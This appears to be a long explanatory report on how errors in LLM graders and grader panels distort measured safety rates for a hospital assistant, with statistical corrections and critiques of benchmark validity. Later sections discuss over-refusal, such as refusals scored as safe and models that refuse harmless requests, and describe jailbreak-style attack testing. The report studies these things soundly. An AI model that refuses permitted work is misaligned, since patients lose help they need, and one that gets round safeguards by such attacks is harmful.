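Kohli tried several ways of making the panel more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number fell to 1.94. Choosing the best grader from each of the seven families did not help either, giving an effective number of only 1.93. Pairs of models from the same company had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

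More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The established Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each grader's typical errors from the votes alone, did worse on MNLI than a simple majority (70.7%). Weighting each vote by the grader's measured accuracy raised the result to 72.2%. Across the four tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Limited gains are to be expected, because no set of weights can produce the right answer when every grader has given the same wrong one.

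These results have limitations. Some of the "errors" are debatable. All nine graders disagreed with the human majority on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most. Debatable items can't fully explain the low effective number, though, since it was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. All four tests also asked graders to choose from two or three fixed answers, and errors may be less correlated when graders have to find faults in a long discharge summary. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now.

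Newer models also seem to share errors. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) compared language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Despite the difference in design, on the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The more expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors too. Part of the overlap may come from the human labels, since on rating scales the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the graders.

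### When a jury beats a single grader

An earlier, more encouraging result helped make panels popular. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large grader with a jury of smaller models from different families, and reported that such juries did better across six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are consistent because Verga and colleagues compared the jury with the average individual grader, while Kohli compares the panel with the best one.

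Kohli's figures show how both can be true. The nine graders had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than the average member but only 0.2 points better than the best. Voting evens out the peculiarities of individual graders, which helps the weak ones most, but the majority can also outvote a strong one. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other graders raised it slightly.

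A hospital may not know which grader is best. Kohli could identify it only because the correct answers were available. If the hospital has no outputs that experts have already judged, a panel at least protects it from relying on the worst of the nine. If it does have them, it should test whether the panel is more accurate than its best member before paying for the rest. *SLMJury* made this comparison for juries of three drawn from its five best graders. The best of the ten possible juries was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader (89.61% against 89.55%) and used three times as much computation. Having models debate their verdicts made the verdicts less accurate.

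Some panels outperform all their members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel at Amazon to check labels for 12,726 product descriptions, for example whether a text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They made 21 graders by giving seven models three versions of the instructions each. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders, but no single grader outperformed the majority vote. A panel of three models with one set of instructions (91.8%) did better than one model with three sets (89.9%), so varying the model helped more than varying the wording.

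The 95.0% agreement with the final labels somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's label as correct wherever the panel agreed with it, and 86% of the products had no human review. The comparison with Kohli is still useful because both panels had about the same effective number, but one clearly improved on its best member while the other mostly did not. An effective number of two or three is a reason not to trust a panel too much, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether the panel is better than one good grader.

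### Sending disputed outputs to a person

A panel can also be useful when it disagrees. The hospital could accept the unanimous verdicts and send the disputed ones to a clinician, who would then spend time on the cases that seem to need it. Three of the studies recorded how often the panel was wrong in each situation:

| Study | Panel wrong when unanimous | Panel wrong when split |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 251 of 681 (36.9%) |
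| Shang and colleagues, safety of actions | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 17 of 46 (37.0%) |
| Scarinci and colleagues, audited labels | 0 of 100 | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), in the second row, is the closest to a safety argument. It tests whether AI agents act safely when they use tools. In one scenario, a user has asked the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but a video-editing program is still running with work that could be lost. Five language models judged whether each agent's next action was safe, and people independently labelled 84 of the actions.

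The panel matched the human labels on 37 of the 38 actions on which it was unanimous, but on only 29 of the 46 on which it was split. Overall it matched 66 of the 84, one more than its best member, Claude Opus 4.6, so voting added almost nothing to accuracy. But the level of agreement was a good guide to which verdicts needed checking. The sample is small, however, and one error in 38 is compatible with a true error rate on unanimous verdicts anywhere from below 1% to about 13%.

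For its main results, AURA-Eval uses the majority verdict of three graders and leaves out any output without a majority. It does not send disputed outputs to people. When three graders choose between "safe" and "unsafe", there is always a majority, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. That may be acceptable for a benchmark that compares many agents, but a hospital that did the same would lose the most useful information from its panel, which is whether the graders disagreed.

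Human review of disputed outputs takes a lot of work. On Kohli's MNLI items, a reviewer who was always right would have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have had to read the 681 of 1,000 items on which the graders disagreed. The other 29 errors would have remained because the graders agreed on those items.

Those unmarked errors are the main weakness of the method. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shared ignorance problem", in which a grader can't penalise a clinical error it does not recognise. If the model that wrote the text learned from the same sources as the grader, it is likely to make the errors that the grader overlooks. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the review, 27 used only graders from the GPT family. A panel may also lack the information it needs. Graders that read only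 the two briefs in the York example would all miss the bleomycin, so they would not disagree about it.

One remedy is to have people also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 100 unanimous labels, and the expert overturned none. That is reassuring for a product catalogue, but if 3% of all the unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

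Another is to look for signs of trouble that a count of votes can't reveal. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for each individual panel verdict that needs no correct answers. It combines up to three signals:

- how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split, according to a statistical model of the graders
- how far each grader's confidence departs from what the other graders' responses would predict
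- how much the verdict depends on conditions that should not matter much, such as which answer comes first

In one example, every grader preferred answer A, but people had preferred B. The verdict would have seemed certain from the votes alone. The risk score marked it for review because the graders' preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong on about 27% of items on average. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, the rate was 14.7%, compared with 17.4% when the best of the simpler measures was used to select the half. Ba and colleagues also compared pairs of right and wrong verdicts with exactly the same pattern of votes, which counting votes can't tell apart better than chance. The score ranked the wrong verdict as riskier in about 69% of these pairs.

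This improves decisions about what to review first, but an error rate of 14.7% is far too high for accepting clinical text without review. The score can also miss the most dangerous kind of error. If every grader confidently overlooks a drug allergy, regardless of which answer comes first, all three signals will be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when graders share systematic errors. They recommend using the score to set review priorities in high-stakes work, not to make automatic decisions.

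A reviewer of disputed outputs is useful only if they tend to be right where the graders are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tried passing a first grader's least confident verdicts to another language model. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, this improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the second model mostly repeated the first one's errors. Using a second model can save money, since the cheap grader handles most cases, but it is a poor substitute for a clinician with access to the patient's record.

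### Votes and chains

Several graders can vote as a panel, or they can work in a chain, where each handles one stage and the next stage relies on the result. Li and colleagues give the example of three graders that check a discharge summary in turn for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. In such a chain, the other graders cannot outvote one that makes a mistake, so any error passes to the next stage.

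If each grader errs on a share *p* of summaries, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a chain of *k* graders is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In a chain of three graders, each answering a different question with an error rate of 15%, at least one errs on 39% of summaries. If all three answered the same question and voted, the majority would be wrong on 6.1% of summaries. (Li and colleagues give 5.7%, which leaves out the cases where all three err.) Adding graders therefore reduces the risk of a wrong judgement when they vote but increases it when they work in a chain, as long as their errors are independent.

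Correlation between graders' errors raises the error rate of a vote but lowers that of a chain. Li and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.6 for graders from one family, which raises the vote's error rate from 6.1% to 11.4%. They write that correlation raises a chain's error rate too, but their own approximate formula gives a drop from 39% to 19%. The formula is right that the rate falls, because when graders err on the same summaries, fewer summaries receive any wrong judgement. If the graders always erred together, both arrangements would fail on 15% of summaries, the same rate as a single grader.

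Li and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are illustrative. The value of 0.6 is particularly uncertain because they took it from a finding that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is different from the correlation between their errors. None of the 49 studies in the review measured how errors build up across several graders.

A hospital might also use a chain as a filter and release a reply only if every grader passes it. Suppose each of three graders misses 10% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of unsafe replies get through, but the filter holds back 27% of safe ones. If the graders share a blind spot that covers 5% of unsafe replies, at least that 5% gets through, and clinicians still have to deal with many false alarms. The hospital can check for a shared blind spot by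 giving the graders replies that clinicians have already judged unsafe and counting how many pass all three.

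## How grader errors distort a measured safety rate

A hospital can estimate how often its assistant gives unsafe replies by running thousands of replies through an automated grader or a panel of graders. The measured rate is the share of replies flagged. It differs from the violation rate, the share that are actually unsafe, because the grader misses some unsafe replies and flags some safe ones. When unsafe replies are rare, most of the flagged replies can be safe.

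### The measured rate when unsafe replies are rare

Some flags come from unsafe replies and the rest from safe ones, so

measured rate = detection rate × violation rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − violation rate)

Suppose 0.1% of replies are unsafe, and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. For 100,000 replies, the expected counts are:

| | Unsafe replies | Safe replies | Total |
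|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

The measured rate also differs little between a safe assistant and a dangerous one. An assistant that never gave an unsafe reply would score 1.00%, and one that gave ten times as many unsafe replies as in the table would score 1.89%.

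Misses pull the measured rate down and false alarms push it up. The two effects cancel at a violation rate of

false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

which is 9.1% for this grader. It overstates the problem below that rate and understates it above. The same grader can therefore make a system look too safe in a test full of hostile prompts, where violations are common, and too dangerous in everyday use.

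### Correcting the measured rate

If the hospital knows both of the grader's rates, it can rearrange the formula:

violation rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Like Collaco and colleagues, they count a correct output as the positive result, so their "specificity" is the detection rate.

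The correction works only if the hospital knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the hospital assumes a rate of 0.9% when the actual rate is 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it assumes 1.1%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. The detection rate matters far less here. If the hospital assumes 80% instead of 90%, the estimate moves only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

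### The cost of a calibration set

To estimate a grader's error rates, people have to label a sample of outputs that the grader has also judged, known as a calibration set. They estimate the detection rate from the outputs they labeled unsafe and the false-alarm rate from those they labeled safe.

Suppose the hospital wants to know a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of safe outputs that people must label is

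1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 152,000

Even then, the corrected violation rate would be uncertain by about ±0.056 percentage points, more than half of the 0.1% it is meant to measure. Clinicians who had labelled that many replies could estimate the rate without the grader by counting the unsafe ones, and that estimate would be uncertain by only ±0.016 percentage points.

A smaller calibration set is affordable, but the hospital then has to carry its uncertainty through to the final estimate. Write *v* for the violation rate, *r* for the measured rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. If the grader judges *n* outputs and people label *s* safe and *u* unsafe ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

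[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*s* + *v*² *d*(1 − *d*)/*u*] ÷ (*d* − *f*)²

With a million graded replies, 2,000 labelled safe replies and 200 labelled unsafe ones, the estimate in the example would be 0.1% plus or minus 0.49 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 2,000 labelled safe replies, so grading another million replies would not noticeably reduce it. A report that mentioned only the million graded replies would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

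Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested their confidence interval, which includes all three terms and some small-sample adjustments. In simulations with a detection rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored grader error almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real preference data from Chatbot Arena, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

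Whether a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone depends on the grader's accuracy and the violation rate. If the grader is right about 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones, it helps only when the violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. If it is right about 99% of each, it helps between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. A hospital that expects one unsafe reply in 1,000, or 0.1%, is well below that range even with a grader that is 99% accurate.

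The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the calibration set to contain a larger share of unsafe outputs than real use does, so the hospital could add known unsafe replies instead of labelling 100,000 ordinary ones to find a hundred. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, takes the grader's measured rate and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in the calibration set. That difference depends on the mix of safe and unsafe outputs, so adding extra unsafe ones biases the result unless the analyst allows for it. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the added replies must still be as hard to judge as unsafe replies in real use. If the hospital adds only blatant errors, it will overestimate the grader's detection rate.

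### Testing against a fixed limit

An assurance case often needs a yes-or-no answer: is the violation rate below the acceptance criterion? Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a statistical test for this. It starts from the assumption that the system is too unsafe and passes it only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. The test has four steps:

1. People label a small calibration set, from which the tester estimates the grader's detection and false-alarm rates.
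2. The tester converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, using the formula above.
3. The tester lowers that limit to allow for chance variation in both the graded outputs and the calibration set.
4. The system passes if its measured rate is below the lowered limit.

For a violation limit of 0.1% and the grader in the example, the second step gives 1.089%. With a million graded replies, 2,000 labelled safe replies and 200 labelled unsafe ones, the third step lowers this to 0.72%. Even an assistant that never gave an unsafe reply would fail, because the grader would flag about 1% of its replies, which is above 0.72%. The hospital would need roughly 35,000 labelled safe replies to give that assistant an even chance of passing.

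The test assumes that the human labels are correct, both sets are independent samples from the same population, and the grader's error rates are the same in both. If these assumptions hold, a system at or above the limit should pass no more than about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues describe this as a finite-sample guarantee, but their bound includes an extra term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures, which matter most to a hospital.

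The experiments used simulated labels, two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and SafeRLHF, a dataset for judging whether a model's answers are harmful. The test kept wrongful passes at about 5%. It passed more of the systems that deserved to pass than human labels alone did, but only when the grader was good. For a system close to a 0.1% limit and a grader with a 90% detection rate, Feng and colleagues' formula requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.07%. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the new test, and both did worse than an ideal version that knew the grader's error rates exactly, a shortfall they call the "oracle gap".

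Their worked examples show how unreliable a small calibration set can be. Four sets of 25 comments, used with the same classifier and grader, gave false-alarm rates of 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. The researchers chose these sets to illustrate cases where two tests disagree, so the spread may be unusually wide. In the 53% case, the cutoff for the measured rate rose so far that the test passed a classifier with a true error rate of 41%, above the 30% allowed.

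### Restricting the grader's plausible error rates

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a small calibration set. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the violation rate and the grader's detection and false-alarm rates together, instead of estimating the grader's error rates first and then inserting them into a formula. It chooses the combination that makes all the observed human and grader labels most probable, considering only detection and false-alarm rates within a plausible range. It calculates this range from the human labels, and more labels make the range narrower.

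The method makes similar assumptions about the human labels and the sampling, and it also requires the ranges to be approximately right. If the ranges exclude the true error rates, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how much data the grader processes. However, the estimate varies less from one calibration set to the next.

On the toxic comments and SafeRLHF data, the basic method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with the strongest existing methods, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. A version that grouped the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, and the typical error by up to about 16%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

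These savings are useful but fall far short of solving the problem of rare failures. Shen and colleagues show that mistakes about the false-alarm rate dominate the bias when failures are rare. At a violation rate of 0.1%, such a mistake biases the estimate about 1,000 times as much as an equally large mistake about the detection rate. Their theory also covers only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence for the method as people would use it is mainly experimental.

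### Equally safe systems with different scores

It is tempting to think that grader error matters less in a comparison, since the same grader judges both systems. That is true only if it makes the same errors on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from tests in which attackers try to make a model produce harmful output. Two systems both give in to half of the attacks, and the grader is 80% accurate on each:

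| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

When violations are rare, a small difference in the grader's false-alarm rate can make one system look much safer than another that is equally safe. If Systems A and B both have a true violation rate of 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of violations from each but wrongly flags 0.5% of A's acceptable outputs and 1.5% of B's, their measured violation rates are 0.59% and 1.59%. Testing more prompts would only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion that A is safer.

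Chouldechova and colleagues cite real causes of differences in grader error between systems. Graders often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful output, which rarely happened with other models. Some attacks use strings of nonsense characters, which may confuse a model into inventing content that graders wrongly count as a successful attack. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system, which few studies of such attacks do.

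*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) contains data on a grader that erred differently under two conditions. The study compared AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, in settings that included a medical practice. A human annotator and a grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, both judged 855 pairs of outputs. Converting the counts into rates gives:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
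| Detection rate | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Unsafe according to the human | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the grader | 13.3% | 33.6% |

The grader correctly detected that memory made the agents less safe, but it measured an increase of 20 percentage points in the unsafe rate, compared with 11 in the human's labels. Correcting both conditions with the average error rates from the pooled labels from both conditions would make this overestimate worse. The corrected unsafe rates would be 3.6% without memory and 26.8% with it, an increase of 23 points.

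### Carrying error rates from one agent to another

Developers who measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new system take the same risk. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out how large the resulting bias is. They count a successful task as positive. With failures or violations as positive instead, the bias in the corrected rate is

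[*v*(*d*₂ − *d*₁) + (1 − *v*)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)] ÷ (*d*₁ − *f*₁)

where *d*₁ and *f*₁ are the grader's rates on the calibration set, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ are its rates on the new system. Suppose the hospital measured a false-alarm rate of 1% on its old assistant, but the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of the new assistant's safe replies because they are longer. If the new assistant's true violation rate is 0.1%, the "corrected" estimate will be 0.66%.

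This can happen even when the grader doesn't know which system it is judging. Agents take different numbers of steps and use different tools, which may make some agents' records harder to judge. In an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three graders judged agents that use websites. They wrongly failed 12% to 16% of successful attempts among the shortest records, but 52% to 82% among the longest or cut-off ones. These figures concern task success, not safety, and don't prove that length caused the errors.

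In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, Ameur and colleagues applied the standard correction using the exact average error rates for the calibration records. The corrected estimates were still off by an average of 24.5 percentage points for the worst-estimated agent, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time. The correction never recovered the agents' true ranking in 250 runs.

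To correct for grader errors, the researchers have people check a random sample of each agent's own outputs, where every output has a known probability of selection. A statistical model predicts the human label for each output from the grader's verdict and other features. For each output that a person checked, the method adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of selection. These corrections cancel the model's errors on average, even if the grader is poor. In the benchmark, they reduced the largest bias to below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

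The selection probabilities don't have to be equal, which helps when violations are rare. In the example, the hospital could have clinicians read all 1,089 flagged replies, so false alarms would no longer inflate the estimate. They would also need to read a random sample of the 98,911 replies that passed. Only ten of those 98,911 are unsafe, so the detection rate would remain very uncertain.

### How often safety graders are wrong

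The error rates in the example are lower than those in most recent measurements. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by government institutes from several countries. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and people also labelled it.

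One grader disagreed with the human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were mostly more lenient than the human raters, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the graders wrongly treated the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human raters counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some graders passed it.

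A disagreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so the hospital can't use it in the correction formula. In this exercise, "fail" also included refusing a harmless task. The samples were small, each combination of agent and language had only one run, and annotators differed over borderline cases such as sending personal data to a doctor.

Other studies provide enough detail to calculate both rates. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then added harmless context, such as why the request was dangerous. A grader could make the same mistake with an assistant that explains its refusals to patients.

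Published error rates can mislead even when the counts behind them are sound. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 responses checked. Since most of those responses were unsafe, the grader flagged about 13% of the safe responses as unsafe and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. The study concludes that its measured attack success rates are lower bounds. With these error rates, that holds only if more than about half of the responses are unsafe, because below that share false alarms outnumber misses.

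The table shows what these graders, and the Mayo Clinic grader from the first section, would report for an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.1% if their error rates stayed the same:

| Grader in | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic study | 90% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 87% | about 13% | about 13% |
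| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 95% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 99% | 16.5% | 16.6% |

The false-alarm rates might well be lower on routine questions, because several of these studies used prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. But the hospital would have to measure the false-alarm rate for its own assistant.

A hospital also cannot assume that all graders err in the same direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that the graders Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they falsely flagged, while another grader did the opposite. Fanar missed between 14 and 20 violations for every false alarm, but only about five when its instructions included worked examples. A hospital that changes the grader's instructions therefore needs a new calibration set. One grader's safety filter also blocked it from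 judging many of the violations, and leaving out those cases would make a system look safer than it is.

Grader reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. The study measured consistency without human reference labels, so it doesn't provide error rates. The finding is still a reason for a hospital to be cautious, because a dangerous reply about fasting or medicines may contain nothing that looks harmful to a layperson.

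Better instructions can reduce some grader errors. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing graders on four expert-graded benchmarks, including one on attacks against a model's safeguards. One clear rubric reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders, while more elaborate methods often did worse. They advise developers to validate a grader against experts in the field before using it.

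### Errors in the human labels

All the corrections assume that the human labels are correct, but people also disagree about safety. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses and settle their disagreements. They still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the agreed label 103 times and Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, 102 times. These figures probably exaggerate the normal error rate because the sample deliberately included many cases on which graders disagreed, although excluding the ambiguous cases, which were the hardest to judge, would tend to lower it.

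Some graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two graders and three people rated the severity of harm in 80 examples on a five-point scale. For final responses, the correlation was 0.82 between graders and people and 0.78 between people. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the narrower task of checking whether answers matched a summary of the expected unsafe answer. The model agreed with each of two annotators on 95% to 96% of 100 examples, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. Both results suggest that graders can replace some human labelling when violations are common.

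Even this level of human agreement is not enough when violations are rare. If clinicians mistakenly label one safe reply in 1,000 as unsafe, they will measure a true violation rate of 0.1% as 0.2%. Correcting the grader against their labels would also give 0.2%, even if the correction were done perfectly. The hospital would need a second, more careful review of every reply the clinicians labelled unsafe and some that they labelled safe.

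## Whether the scores measure safety

A score can be misleading even when the grader agrees with clinicians on every reply, because the test may contain the wrong questions or its definition of "unsafe" may leave out things that harm patients. Correcting for grader error therefore cannot ensure a score's validity, which is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

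Chouldechova and colleagues, who showed how uneven grader errors can give two equally safe systems different scores, explain validity by analogy with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the people in the trial. To call the new treatment better, researchers must generalise to future patients and accept three-year survival as a fair measure of "better", given side effects and cost. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however large the trial.

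They argue that a comparison of scores is meaningful if the quantities behind the scores are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the scores are valid measurements of those quantities.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the second had a single try. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. In another study, an older Llama model complied with 31% of 160 plain requests on a single try. When Chouldechova and colleagues made each of those requests 50 times, the model complied at least once with 83% of them, although they used a different grader and settings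 from the original study.

A hospital could reasonably want to know either an assistant's risk of failing per reply or its risk of failing at least once over many replies. If an assistant answers a certain question dangerously 1% of the time, each patient who asks it runs a 1% risk, but if 392 patients ask, at least one will almost certainly get a dangerous answer. The hospital therefore can't compare one assistant's risk per reply with another's risk of failing at least once.

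Differences in how much people use each model can also confuse safety comparisons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases, yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol because, by the same rough estimates, about 20 times as many of these conversations take place on ChatGPT as on Claude. A health ministry might care about the total, but a hospital choosing one assistant for its own patients needs the rate per conversation.

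### Test items that are not harmful

Content validity is the extent to which test items represent what the test is supposed to measure. The 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, are an example of poor content validity. Their creators meant each one to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

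These figures are less alarming than they look, because some of the requests behind them were harmless or borderline. One adult-content request was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the policies under which a helpful answer to either would be a violation. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. The original study nevertheless reported success rates above 80% in this category, treating the answers as breaches of an explicit ban.

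If a hospital's safety test counted any answer to "When should I stop drinking before my operation?" as risky medical advice, an assistant that gave the right time would get a worse safety score than one that said nothing.

A more precise definition of "unsafe" is not enough to ensure that a score measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that rule perfectly, but the score would still not measure safety.

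A benchmark can also leave out relevant risks. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers knew about and defined in advance. Only 72 specify which risks they cover. If a hospital relies on one that doesn't, it may not notice that the benchmark has no items about medicines.

### Refusal counted as safety

Most studies of attacks on language models treat a refusal as the safe outcome. That makes sense for a request to help with a weapon, but in a hospital a refusal can be dangerous. A patient who asks whether chest pain is normal after surgery needs to be told to get help at once, and an assistant that declines to discuss medical matters may delay that help.

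Blanket caution can score surprisingly well even on tests that include safe cases. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged records that are truly unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time detects everything, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Its score is therefore

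F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

Labelling every record unsafe would earn an F1 score of 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. If the score were instead the average of the share of unsafe records detected and the share of safe records passed, labelling every record unsafe would earn 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

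An agent can also score well on safety because it is unable to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its score does not separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. It may have refused more of the harmful AgentHarm tasks than the other models did, or it may have been unable to finish them. If it was unable to finish them, a more capable successor would score as less safe even if it refused just as often.

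One partial remedy is to count unnecessary refusals as well. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that penalise refusals of harmless ones. A hospital that sees only the first score could choose the assistant that is least useful to its patients.

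### Similarity to a reference text

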